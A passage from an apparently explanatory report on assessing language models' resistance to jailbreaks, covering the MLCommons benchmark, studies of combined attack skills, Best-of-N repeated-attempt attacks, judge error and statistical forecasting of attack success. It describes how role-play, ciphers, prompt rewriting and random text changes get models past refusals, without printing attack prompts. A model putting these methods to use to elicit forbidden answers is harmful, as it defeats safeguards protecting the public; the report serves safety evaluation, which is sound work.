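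MLCommons keeps its entire attack set private to stop developers from training on it and to avoid helping attackers. This makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the sample is representative, so MLCommons lets authorised auditors see the evidence. The current release covers only single text prompts, and MLCommons aims to cover every category of its taxonomy without testing every variant.

### Are new attacks made of old parts?

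Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial Déjà Vu* that new attacks mostly rearrange familiar techniques. If they are right, a well-chosen sample could represent future attacks as well as present ones. They call each tactic within a jailbreak a skill. One skill, presenting a request as academic work, appears in several otherwise different attacks.

The researchers collected 32 attack papers published over two years and used an automated pipeline to extract the skills. They then applied dictionary learning, a statistical method that looks for a small set of building blocks from which it can approximately reconstruct every item in a collection:

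skill ≈ w₁ × primitive₁ + w₂ × primitive₂ + …

The method sets nearly all the weights w to zero, so each skill uses only a few primitives. Language models then write a readable description of each primitive.

To test the idea, the researchers built the dictionary from attacks published before 15 August 2024 and used it to reconstruct the skills in later ones. Reconstructing each later skill took only about five to seven primitives. As the researchers added more of the earlier attacks, their score for how well the dictionary explained the later skills rose, then levelled off.

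The project page for *Adversarial Déjà Vu* says that the dictionary reduces 16,901 skills to about 397 primitives. That would be a 43-fold reduction, but the page also gives a figure of about 35-fold. The two figures probably differ because 16,901 counts the skills from all 32 papers, while only the earlier attacks went into the dictionary. If so, the dictionary started from roughly 14,000 skills.

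The result is weaker evidence than it first appears. There are about five trillion ways to choose six primitives from 397, and the method can also adjust their weights, so we would expect it to be able to describe most new skills. The papers end in November 2024, so the test extended only about three months ahead. The levelling-off could mean either that later attacks contained little new or that they contained something that no number of earlier attacks would explain.

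Combining known techniques can also produce an attack much more effective than the techniques alone. The bijection learning attack combines two familiar ideas, encoding a request and teaching the model through the prompt, yet it did far better than the published encodings. Someone could have listed both techniques in advance without predicting that result.

The training experiment is more persuasive, because it tests whether learning old skills helps a model resist new attacks. In what they call Adversarial Skill Compositional Training, the researchers trained two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Zephyr 7B, on many different combinations of primitives. The trained models gave fewer harmful answers to unseen attacks, including conversations of several turns, and still rarely refused harmless requests. One of them resisted most attack families better than OpenAI's o4-mini. Dabas and colleagues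 conclude that covering more skills is key and that more training data alone is not enough. By the same reasoning, the variety of skills in a test set matters more than the number of prompts.

### Do different attacks exploit the same weakness?

Attacks that look different might still affect a model in the same way. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024) looks for shared effects in four open models. For each type of jailbreak, the researchers recorded the model's internal activity with and without the jailbreak and took the average difference, which they called a jailbreak vector. They then subtracted one type's vector from the model's internal activity while it responded to successful jailbreaks of various types.

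Subtracting the vectors stopped most of the selected jailbreaks, all of which had worked before. The average success rate fell below 14% for every vector on every model, and was often zero. Subtracting a random vector of the same size left the rate between 57% and 71%, so disruption alone can't explain the effect. A vector from one kind of role-play could even stop optimised strings of gibberish. However, the researchers did not test Base64, the ROT13 letter cipher or conversations of several turns, which seem to be among the methods most different from role-play.

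In a later paper, *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026) report similar results. They found that families of jailbreaks with very different texts overlap substantially in a model's internal activity. When they used a small number of training examples, choosing them to cover different patterns of activity worked better than choosing them for different wording. Some of these researchers also worked on *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, so the two studies are not fully independent.

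*AttentionSwitch* (2026) tests this idea with a defence that adjusts selected parts of the model's attention. The researchers trained the defence on different kinds of harmful prompts and measured how many attacks it rejected on average.

| Harmful examples used in training | Attacks rejected | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests only | 96.4% | 10.3% |
| Jailbreaks written by people only | 98.3% | 11.1% |
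| Optimised strings only | 97.2% | 11.4% |
| All three | 96.6% | 10.1% |

A defence built without any jailbreak examples did almost as well as one built with both kinds. This supports a common weakness, but it fits poorly with the claim from Dabas and colleagues that defenders need to cover many skills. The methods differ, so both findings may be right. Even with an average of 96%, one family of attacks could still often succeed, and an attacker would choose that family.

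The best evidence against a single common mechanism comes from Kirch, Weisser and colleagues' *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024). They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and ran the prompts on five open models. They then trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to predict from the prompt alone whether a jailbreak would succeed. Half the examples were successes, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

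The probes correctly predicted whether an attack would succeed more than 80% of the time for three models and at least 70% for the other two when they had seen the attack method in training. The researchers then left each of the ten most successful methods out of training in turn. Mean accuracy on the omitted method was typically under 70% and often below 50%. In those cases, signs of success in the familiar attacks were misleading for the new one. The exception was a Mistral model, which the researchers describe as not safety-tuned, where predictions were consistently better.

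Some of these failures may be due to small samples of successful attacks. On one Llama model, even the best attack succeeded on only 14% of the requests, or 42. A probe can also learn superficial features of the attacks it was trained on and miss a deeper feature that they share with the new one. Even so, if all jailbreaks shared one simple, obvious feature, the probes should have found it.

The two sets of results are compatible. A jailbreak succeeds only if the model doesn't refuse, so strengthening refusal may stop many kinds of attack. But attacks can prevent refusal in different ways, as Ifebi and colleagues found for requests in Turkish and Yoruba. Developers can therefore hope to find defences that work against many families of attack, but an assessor still can't predict one family's success rate from another's.

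### How much do combinations add?

Even a dictionary of only 400 primitives gives an attacker 79,800 different pairs to try. The number of sets of three is

(400 × 399 × 398) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 10,586,800,

even before the attacker decides on their order or wording.

Most combinations of transformations probably don't make an attack more effective. *Compositional Jailbreaking* (Bugnot, Choio and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite 520 harmful requests with all 132 ordered pairs of 12 common transformations, such as translation, role-play and fictional framing. It tested the results on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and a DeepSeek model. Depending on the model, only 5% to 14% of the pairs preserved both transformations and succeeded more often than either one alone. No pair did so on all three models.

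Sometimes the second transformation erased the first. Odd spelling, for instance, rarely survived a later rewrite. The researchers dropped about half the pairs because too few prompts kept both changes, and counted those pairs as failures. Of the remaining pairs, roughly 10% to 28% succeeded more often than either transformation alone. Many others outperformed only the weaker one. Adding fiction to a weak attack usually strengthened it, but fiction alone worked even better, succeeding 47% to 70% of the time.

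These results come from older models and a deliberately simple method. Bugnot and colleagues also compared average success rates. A pair with a low average may still break requests that neither part breaks alone. This would raise union coverage, the share of requests that at least one attack breaks. Huang's weaker transformations contributed in this way.

Attackers can also search for combinations that work. *h4rm3l* (Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a small programming language for describing attacks as sequences of basic text transformations, along with a program that searches for sequences that succeed on a given model. The program found 2,656 successful new attacks on six models from 2024 or earlier, with success rates above 90% in some cases. A low average success rate across all combinations therefore offers little protection from someone who can search for the effective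 ones. If only one in a thousand of the 10.6 million sets of three worked, there would still be more than 10,000 working sets to find.

Whether this gives attackers a lasting advantage depends on how much protecting against one combination also protects against others. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study this mathematically in *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (listed by ICML as *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Attacks on Large Language Models via Compositional Skills*). In their model, an attacker hides a request behind a combination of k skills, and a defender divides a limited budget c among the possible combinations. One unit of budget fully protects against one combination. The attacker knows where protection is weakest and attacks there.

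For a single forbidden request, and if protection never carries over, the attacker's chance of success is

1 − c / (number of combinations of k skills).

The defender's best strategy is to spread the budget evenly, which leaves very little for each combination when there are millions. Wu and colleagues call this a conservative case, and their general formula also includes carry-over, the share of each unit of protection that also applies to every other combination. The table applies that formula to 400 skills and a budget of 100 units, using invented carry-over rates.

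| Carry-over | One skill | Two skills | Three skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 99.9% | 99.999% |
| 0.5% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The attacker almost always wins by combining skills when there is no carry-over, but never wins when carry-over is only 1%, because small amounts of protection from 100 units add up to complete protection everywhere. Real protection won't add up so neatly, and carry-over will be strong between some attacks and absent between others. Adding skills may also hurt the attacker, since more complicated prompts can produce less useful answers. But the example shows that the number of combinations matters much less than whether they exploit separate weaknesses.

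An assessor can measure how well a defence's protection carries over on a particular model by comparing the success rates of held-out attack families with those of the families the defence was built to stop. If a held-out family succeeds much more often, protection has not carried over to it, and the test set needs more attacks of that kind. To choose combinations, the assessor can start with single methods from every group and then search for pairs that work on the model under test. Pairs that worked on another model are a poor substitute, since none of the 132 pairs that Bugnot and colleagues tried did better than both of its component methods on as many as three models.

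## Running the test and counting successes

After choosing the requests and attacks, the assessor gives the model each request in plain words and then again using each prompting method. A human or machine judge marks every answer as forbidden or acceptable, and the assessor compares the marks for the plain requests with those for the attacks. The plain version matters because models answer some forbidden requests without any jailbreak, as GPT-3.5 did in Shen and colleagues' test.

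Pairing also keeps the comparison fair. Because every request appears in both halves of the test, a higher rate under attack can't come from easier requests. MLCommons calls the difference the resilience gap:

resilience gap = share of safe answers to plain requests − share of safe answers under attack.

A gap of 10 points means ten more unsafe answers per hundred when the requests arrive as jailbreaks.

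### The MLCommons benchmark

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, released in October 2026, describes the many choices that go into such a test. MLCommons began with about 12,000 practice prompts from AILuminate and selected 264, or 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm. It tested the prompts on 12 systems, kept only those that at least two systems answered unsafely, and favoured those that most systems answered safely. Two reviewers then picked the final set, preferring short, direct requests that were easy to transform. This selection leaves room for an attack to raise the rate of unsafe answers. It also means that the plain-request rate describes these 264 requests and not forbidden requests in general, because MLCommons excluded any request that all 12 systems answered safely.

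The eight systems under test all have open weights, and MLCommons chose them mainly by number of downloads. Three have up to 31 billion parameters and five are larger. MLCommons left out closed models because it wanted to control who kept copies of its prompts, and because some companies' terms may forbid adversarial testing. The results therefore don't directly measure how products such as ChatGPT or Claude would perform.

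MLCommons implemented twelve attacks and reports results for eleven. It dropped the other, which used deceptive framing, because the automated judge could not score it properly. That was reasonable, but it removed one of the taxonomy's eight categories from the results. MLCommons also left out requests for specialised advice, such as legal or medical questions, because its safety standard requires only a disclaimer for these, and somebody who uses a jailbreak is already ignoring disclaimers.

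Through an oversight, one attack used Qwen 2.5 7B to write its prompts even though that model was among the eight under test. MLCommons had also tuned the attacks' settings on three models, including this one. It kept the result but warns that the gap for this model may be too large.

Across all systems and attacks, the average share of unsafe answers rose 7.57 points, from 11.08% to 18.65%. The table shows some of the kinds of harm included in these averages.

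| Kind of harm | Unsafe, plain | Unsafe, under attack | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | +15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | +14.20 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | +9.57 |
| Privacy | 17.71% | 20.60% | +2.89 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |
| All 11 kinds | 11.08% | 18.65% | +7.57 |

On plain requests, the systems looked about thirteen times safer on violent crime than on sexual content, but the difference almost disappeared under attack. MLCommons suggests that attacks have the most refusals to overcome on the requests that systems refuse most reliably in plain form. However, the plain figures rest on only 192 answers for each kind of harm (24 requests to each of eight systems), so 1.56% is three answers.

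Success rates varied more between attacks than between kinds of harm. Role-play and templates drew unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, and requests wrapped in a structured format did so 32.8% of the time. Encodings, overriding instructions and small changes to the text each succeeded between 12.0% and 14.9% of the time, barely above the rate for plain requests. The overall rate of 18.65% averages over all of these attacks, but an attacker can choose whichever works best.

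The average also obscures a difference between smaller and larger systems. The three smaller systems had a mean gap of about 21 points, and the mean of all eight was 7.57, so the five larger ones must have averaged about zero. The overall mean therefore doesn't represent the typical effect of a jailbreak on either group.

### Systems that did better under attack

Three of the larger systems, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe answers to the jailbreaks than to the plain requests. Attackers are still no worse off than ordinary users, because they can always ask plainly. MLCommons lists several possible explanations. The systems may not have understood the transformed requests, or the judge may not have understood the disguised answers. The systems may also have detected signs of a jailbreak and refused because of them, whatever the request was about. Only the last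 would count as a defence, and it might fail against a jailbreak with unfamiliar signs. The published results aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

A tester can learn more by following each request separately. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security*, tested 11 models on 100 harmful requests and counted changes in both directions, from safe to harmful and from harmful to safe. On the small open model Ministral 8B, 16 attacks that need no access to the weights cut the average rate of harmful answers from 55.2% to 24.8%. Per 100 requests, the averages work out roughly like this:

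| | Harmful under attack | Safe under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful when plain | 16 | 39 |
| Safe when plain | 9 | 36 |

The typical attack on Ministral turned a refusal into an answer for about nine in every hundred requests. The overall rate fell because the attack also stopped the model from answering 39 requests that it would have answered if asked plainly. Hong and colleagues found that a model sometimes answered a direct request but could not understand the same request written as code, reversed text or a picture made of letters.

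The same count changes the comparison between the six commercial models and five small open ones. The attacks made about the same share of answers newly harmful in both groups, 20.4% and 21.2%, but they made 4.2% newly safe on the commercial models and 20.3% on the open ones. A single before-and-after difference would have made the open models look far more resistant to jailbreaks, although much of that apparent resistance was failure to follow the prompt. An assessor who finds a small or negative difference should therefore read the answers that became safe and separate refusals from confused replies.

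### One attack with many settings

Most attacks have settings, such as the persona, the number of rounds or the difficulty of a code, and papers usually report the setting that worked best. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose two further numbers. One is union coverage:

union coverage = requests that at least one tested setting breaks / all requests tested.

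The other, the variant sensitivity measure, expresses how far the best setting stands above the average one:

variant sensitivity = (best success rate − mean success rate) / best success rate.

It is zero if all settings do equally well and approaches one if almost all the success comes from a few.

Their main example uses PAIR, an attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the prompt based on the target's replies. They tested three sets of instructions for that second model, each with one, two or three rounds of rewriting, which makes nine settings. The table shows the share of 100 HarmBench requests for which each setting jailbroke the open model Mistral-7B.

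| Instructions to the rewriting model | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 19% | 42% | 53% |
| Logical appeal | 17% | 31% | 55% |
| Endorsement by an authority | 24% | 47% | 69% |
| At least one of the three | 48% | 75% | 88% |

The best setting broke 69% of the requests and the mean across settings was 39.7%, so variant sensitivity is (69 − 39.7) / 69 = 0.425. At least one setting broke 88% of the requests. A developer who fixed only the requests that the best setting broke would still leave 19 of the 100 open to the other settings.

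The mean and the variant sensitivity both depend on which settings the tester includes. The mean of 39.7% includes attacks that stopped after one round, and an attacker has little reason to stop so early. For the three-round settings alone, the mean rises to 59% and variant sensitivity falls to about 0.14. A tester could also raise variant sensitivity by adding settings that hardly work.

Union coverage also rises with every extra try, even if the settings don't differ in kind. Suppose every request were equally easy to break and each attempt succeeded or failed by luck. Three attempts with success rates of 19%, 17% and 24% would break 49% of the requests, and the three one-round settings broke 48%. So the one-round results don't support Maple and colleagues' conclusion that different instructions suit different requests. To test that, they would have to run the best setting three times and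 check whether it broke fewer requests than the three different settings together. An attacker gains from the extra tries either way, so the union is still the better guide to exposure.

Hong and colleagues found a similar spread in an attack that uses a helper model to recast the request as an analysis task. The attack succeeded on 27% to 61% of requests to Qwen3 8B, depending on which of four helpers it used. At least one of the four succeeded on 88% of requests, which an assessor could not have inferred from any single helper's success rate.

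Test settings can change which of two attacks looks stronger. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares two attacks on the small open model Vicuna, one built on nested fiction and one that rewrites the request. The fiction attack scored 32% with one answer per request, and the rewriting attack scored 64% with up to 25. When both were limited to five answers per request, the fiction attack scored 66% and the rewriting attack 16%. The rewriting attack also had fewer starting points in that comparison, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal. Still, a table that lists 64% next to 32% without the number of tries is nearly useless for comparing the attacks.

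Maple and colleagues' other example is bijection learning, in which the prompt teaches the model a code. They tested 36 settings, varying the number of letters the code leaves unchanged and the number of teaching examples. On Mistral-7B, the best setting worked on 81% of the requests, and the average across settings was 15.9%. For every request, at least one setting worked.

The setting that scored 81% leaves all 26 letters unchanged. The request reaches the model in ordinary English, inside a prompt about learning a code, so the result does not measure the effect of a cipher. Removing the six settings with an unchanged alphabet greatly changes the results.

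| Model | Best of all 36 settings | Best with a real code | Union of all 36 | Union with a real code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 81% | 28% | 100% | at least 42% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 4% | 85% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 8% | 43% | 16% |

Maple and colleagues do not report how often the models answered the plain requests, so some of the 81% may have needed no attack. The models are also small (0.6 to 8 billion parameters) and are probably poor at learning a new code. Huang and colleagues' codes, which did change the letters, worked far better on the much stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two measures are worth adopting, but these values are weak evidence about a large commercial model.

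### How far to trust the judge

All these rates depend on how success is judged. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open models with 50 harmful requests and scored the results in three ways. Keyword matching counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. A trained classifier rated the risk of each answer. A larger Qwen3 model used the StrongREJECT rubric to score whether each answer refused and how specific and convincing it was.

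Translating the requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic scored 96.0% by keywords, 62.7% by the classifier and 2.7% by the rubric. It ranked first among the eight attacks by the first two methods and last by the third. The researchers read the 50 answers from Vicuna that a scoring model had picked as the most successful and found that 31 translated the request back into English without refusing or helping.

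The rubric was not the strictest judge for every attack. The nested-fiction attack had a success rate of 0% under the classifier and 37.3% under the rubric. An assessor therefore can't correct for a lenient judge by subtracting the same amount from every attack's score.

The success rate also depends on what the judge is given to read. Hong and colleagues had the HarmBench classifier judge the same saved answers twice. It marked 83% to 94% of them as harmful when given the attack prompt beside each answer, depending on the helper model used in the attack, but only 3% to 18% when given the original plain request instead. For any one helper model, the two figures were 71 to 87 points apart. A third judge, which read only the answers, gave rates between 27% and 61%. Nobody had labelled these answers by hand, so it isn't known which set of rates is most accurate.

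Newer judges still disagree. In *MultiBreak*, two recently released safety models used as judges gave success rates about 30 percentage points apart for the same attacks on two open models. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that model judges are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, but better at spotting explicit harms such as violence.

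If people label a sample of the answers, the assessor can estimate the judge's errors and correct for them. Sensitivity is the share of forbidden answers that the judge catches, and specificity is the share of acceptable answers that it passes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this formula, which dates from 1978:

corrected rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

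Suppose a judge catches 90% of forbidden answers and passes 95% of acceptable ones. If the measured success rate is 12%, the corrected rate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 8.2%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that with a weak judge the denominator gets close to zero, so small errors in the estimates produce large changes in the corrected rate.

This correction can give impossible results, as it does for the MLCommons benchmark. In the labelled sample, the benchmark's judge passed 16.4% of the unsafe answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe. A judge with those error rates would flag at least 37.9% of any system's answers, even if none were unsafe. Yet it flagged only 18.65% under attack and 11.08% on plain requests. For the 18.65%, the formula gives a corrected rate of minus 42%.

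The error rates from the sample therefore can't hold across the whole benchmark. The sample contained 859 answers to 15 requests, and probably had a larger share of difficult cases than the benchmark does. A judge seldom mistakes a flat refusal for help, so a test with many of them would produce fewer false alarms. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) finds that judges become unreliable when the attack, the model under test or the kind of harm changes.

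The judge's errors also affect the resilience gap. Subtracting one rate from the other cancels them only if they are equally common in both halves of the test, and MLCommons says that answers to jailbreaks are harder to judge. If, to use invented figures, the judge wrongly flagged 5% of safe answers to plain requests and 12% of safe answers to jailbreaks, a system that never gave an unsafe answer would show a gap of 7 points. Similar false-alarm rates across subjects could also help explain why the rates for all 11 kinds of harm were so close together under attack. MLCommons considers its judge stable enough to grade systems against one another but warns against treating the percentages as precise.

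Human labels also have limits. Nine people labelled the same 40 answers for MLCommons and agreed well on the final verdict, with a reliability score of 0.88. They agreed much less on the two ratings it was based on, which scored 0.54 and 0.63. Each remaining answer had only one labeller.

A small error rate becomes a large one when the attacker has many tries and a single success is enough. If a judge wrongly reports success for a share f of failed attempts, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false success in N attempts is

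1 − (1 − f)^N.

With f = 1% and N = 100, a model that refused perfectly would appear to fail on 1 − 0.99^100 = 63% of the requests. The true figure could be lower because real mistakes are not fully independent, since a judge may misread two similar odd answers or get both right.

Nguyen and colleagues found that both real and false successes accumulate over repeated tries. They sent 50 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B, trying each one 100 times. After one try, none of the three judges (keyword matching, the classifier and the rubric) had registered a success. After 100 tries, keyword matching reported success on every request, the classifier on 80% and the rubric on 50%. One researcher's informal reading of the answers gave about 42%. Repetition had evidently broken some refusals, but many of the other apparent successes were incoherent text that happened to contain words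 from the request. When a test allows many tries, people need to check the answers marked as successes, because false successes accumulate among them.

### Whether the answers are useful

An answer can break the rules and still be of no use to an attacker. MLCommons rates each answer on whether it treats the harmful act as acceptable and on whether it gives information that would help someone carry it out. For most kinds of harm, the top rating on either scale makes the answer unsafe, so an answer that clearly endorses a crime counts even if it explains nothing. That works as a standard for how a product should behave, but someone estimating what attackers could do would want the ratings for practical help separately. The StrongREJECT rubric comes closer to rating practical help, though it measures whether an answer is convincing, not whether it is correct.

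Checking whether dangerous instructions are correct requires experts and may itself be dangerous. Researchers instead put harmless questions with known answers into jailbreak prompts and use the drop in the model's accuracy as a measure of the jailbreak tax. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, a May 2026 paper by Anthropic's researchers, tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models with five multiple-choice tests, mostly in biology. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best, as a determined attacker would.

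The loss can be absolute or relative, and the two are easy to confuse:

absolute loss = plain accuracy − jailbroken accuracy

relative loss = 1 − (jailbroken accuracy / plain accuracy).

A fall from 60% to 40% is an absolute loss of 20 percentage points and a relative loss of 33%. The table gives the averages for the weakest and strongest configurations in the study.

| Model | Plain accuracy | Jailbroken accuracy | Absolute loss | Relative loss |
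|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 61.2% | 40.8% | 20.4 points | 33.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 83.6% | 76.5% | 7.1 points | 7.7% |

The researchers calculated the relative loss for each test and then averaged the results, so the last column differs slightly from the value calculated from the first two.

Most of Opus 4.6's loss in accuracy came from one test, on multi-step procedures for cloning DNA, where it fell from 97.0% to 73.2%. The average loss on the other four tests was about 3 points. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking beat the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak on all five tests. An attacker who jailbreaks a strong model may therefore get better answers than an honest user of a weaker one, which can't be seen from either kind of loss alone.

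For Haiku, the relative loss probably understates the damage, because it includes marks that guessing would earn. GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, offers four options per question, so guessing alone scores about 25%. Haiku's score on it fell from 64.6% to 39.1%, a relative loss of 39%, but its margin above guessing shrank by 64%.

Much of the tax seems to come from decoding ciphers. In a sample of transcripts, models that decoded the text correctly usually went on to answer correctly, and Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku could not. Role-play and similar jailbreaks only slightly reduced the stronger models' performance. If this trend continues, the tax on Claude models released since then should be smaller still. The researchers advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks making a model less capable when arguing that the model is safe.

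The tax also depends on the attack. According to the same paper, earlier work by Nikolić and colleagues on Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku found almost no tax for many-shot prompting but a tax of more than 90% for some attacks that have a model rephrase the request, including PAIR. If taxes were similarly high on Mistral-7B, many of the 88 requests in Maple and colleagues' union would have produced answers of little value. Measuring the success rate and the tax on the same model with the same attack would show whether they did.

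Jailbreaks may reduce performance more on longer tasks. In a preliminary test, the Anthropic researchers gave 30 open-ended biology tasks to a version of Opus 4.6 that could use tools and had not been trained to refuse. Nine jailbreaks cut its scores by an average of 40% in relative terms. This figure is rough because the agent didn't consistently use the ciphers it was told to use, and a skilled attacker might adapt the jailbreaks better.

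The method assumes that a jailbreak reduces accuracy as much on forbidden questions as on harmless ones. The study covers one company's models and essentially one science. An assessor worried about a different subject, such as fraud or malicious code, can easily repeat the measurement with harmless questions from that field and the attacks that succeeded against the model being tested.

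## Estimating risk in use from a limited test

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

If, for example, one attempt in 100,000 got a forbidden answer, a test of 500 attempts would find no forbidden answers 99.5% of the time, but a million attempts by users would produce about ten. Even if 1,000 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could be as high as 0.3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), and at that rate a million similar attempts would succeed about 3,000 times.

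The assessor therefore has to extrapolate. Risk grows with use because one attacker can try the same request many times and because many people can each ask something different. These need separate forecasts, since the risk from repeated attempts depends on the requests that are hardest to break, while the risk from many users depends on the few prompts most likely to succeed.

### Best-of-N jailbreaking

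Best-of-N jailbreaking relies almost entirely on repetition. A program makes small random changes to a request, for instance to its spelling and capitalization, and sends it to the model. It repeats this with new changes until it gets a forbidden answer or has made N attempts.

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, tried this on 159 HarmBench requests with up to 10,000 attempts each. They got forbidden answers to 89% of the requests from GPT-4o, 78% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% from Gemini 1.5 Pro. When they made each request once in plain words, Claude answered one of the 159 and Gemini answered none. With Claude, 100 attempts were enough to get answers to 41% of the requests. The researchers read every answer their judge model flagged, but they counted partial answers as successes.

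Repetition works partly because a model chooses each token at random, according to the probabilities it has calculated, so it may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. Random changes to the text add further variety. With 500 attempts per request, they got harmful answers to between 3.5 and 22 times as many requests as repeating the text unchanged, depending on the model. But resending a successful prompt got another harmful answer only about 20% of the time. A single attempt is therefore weak evidence of how often a prompt will work.

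Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate rose with N in a regular way:

−log(success rate) = a × N^(−b).

This is a power law like the one for many-shot prompting, but N counts separate attempts instead of examples within one prompt. The constants a and b differ between models. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the two published points are 41% at 100 attempts and 78% at 10,000. A curve through them has a b of about 0.28 and gives 62% at 1,000 attempts and 88% at 100,000.

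Such a curve would let an assessor run a small test and predict the result of a large one. When fitted to the first 1,000 attempts on text requests, it predicted the success rate at 10,000 attempts with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. For models that ended with high success rates, the predictions were consistently too low, which is more dangerous than overestimating the risk.

### From a fixed chance to a varying one

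The simplest model of repetition gives every attempt the same chance of success, p. If the attempts are independent, all N fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one success has the same form as a judge's chance of at least one false success:

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% for 100 attempts and 98% for 400. The chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, much faster than under a power law.

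Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) noticed this conflict and reanalyzed the Best-of-N data in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. For each request, the chance that every attempt would fail did fall exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. The average over all requests fell more slowly because the requests varied so much in difficulty. Attackers succeed on the easy requests within a few attempts, and after that the average depends on the hard ones.

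A more realistic model therefore lets the chance vary from request to request. A common choice is the Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, α and β, and a mean of α / (α + β). If a request's chance of success is p, it survives N attempts with probability (1 − p)^N. Averaging this over the Beta distribution gives the share of requests that survive, and subtracting that share from one gives the success rate:

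success rate after N attempts = 1 − B(α, β + N) / B(α, β).

B is the beta function, a standard integral that most statistical software can calculate. When α = 1, B(1, β) is simply 1/β, so the arithmetic is easy. Beta(1, 99) has a mean chance of 1%, and the formula becomes

1 − 99 / (99 + N).

For 100 attempts this is 1 − 99/199, or 50%. For 400 it is 1 − 99/499, or 80%. The table compares the fixed chance with two Beta distributions. All three have a mean of 1%, but the chance varies most between requests in the last column.

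| Attempts per request | Every request at 1% | Beta(1, 99) | Beta(0.5, 49.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.2% | 8.8% |
| 100 | 63% | 50% | 43% |
| 400 | 98% | 80% | 67% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 99% | 93% |

After ten attempts, the columns differ by less than a percentage point, far too little to detect with 100 requests. After 400 attempts, they differ by up to 31 points. An assessor who knows only the average success rate of a single attempt can't tell which column applies. To find out how much the requests differ, the assessor has to try each one many times.

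The Beta model also shows why progress slows. Under Beta(1, 99), if 100 attempts at a request have failed, the next one has an average chance of 1 / (1 + 99 + 100), or 0.5%, of succeeding. Each request's own chance stays the same, but the easier requests have dropped out.

When N is large, the share of requests that survive is roughly proportional to N^(−α). With α = 1, doubling the attempts halves the number of survivors, while with α = 0.5 it takes four times as many attempts to do so. This matches the power law that Hughes and colleagues found for −log(success rate), which nearly equals the surviving share once that share is small. Schaeffer and colleagues proved more generally that, under mild conditions, the surviving share follows a power law with exponent b if and only if the distribution of p, the chance of success per attempt, is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero. The rest of the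 distribution hardly affects the surviving share when N is large.

This explains an exception in the original data, where success on Llama 3 8B rose faster than any power law. The attack broke every request within its budget, so the test set contained none of the very hard requests that produce the slow decline.

### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned the Beta model into a forecasting method. They try each request n times, count the successes, and find the α and β that make those counts most likely. They then start from the success rate measured at n attempts and extend it:

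forecast for N attempts = 1 − (1 − rate at n) × (n/N)^α.

If 100 attempts break 60% of the requests and α is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.4, or 84%. This formula works only if the numbers of attempts are large compared with β. For Beta(1, 99), it predicts 88% at 400 attempts from the result at 100, but the correct figure is 80%. The researchers supply a correction for such cases, but say that β was usually below 2 in practice.

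They tested the method with three attacks on GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 8B, using the same 159 requests and two automated judges. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which takes the success rate observed for each request as its true chance, was off by 12.04 points. It does badly because it assumes that if all 100 attempts at a request fail, every later attempt will fail too. For random text changes on GPT-4.1 mini, the actual rate was 92.6% according to one judge, while the Beta method predicted 89.4% and the simpler one 77.2%.

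The Beta forecasts were good, but nine of the twelve were too low. The Beta model may slightly overestimate how many requests are extremely hard to break.

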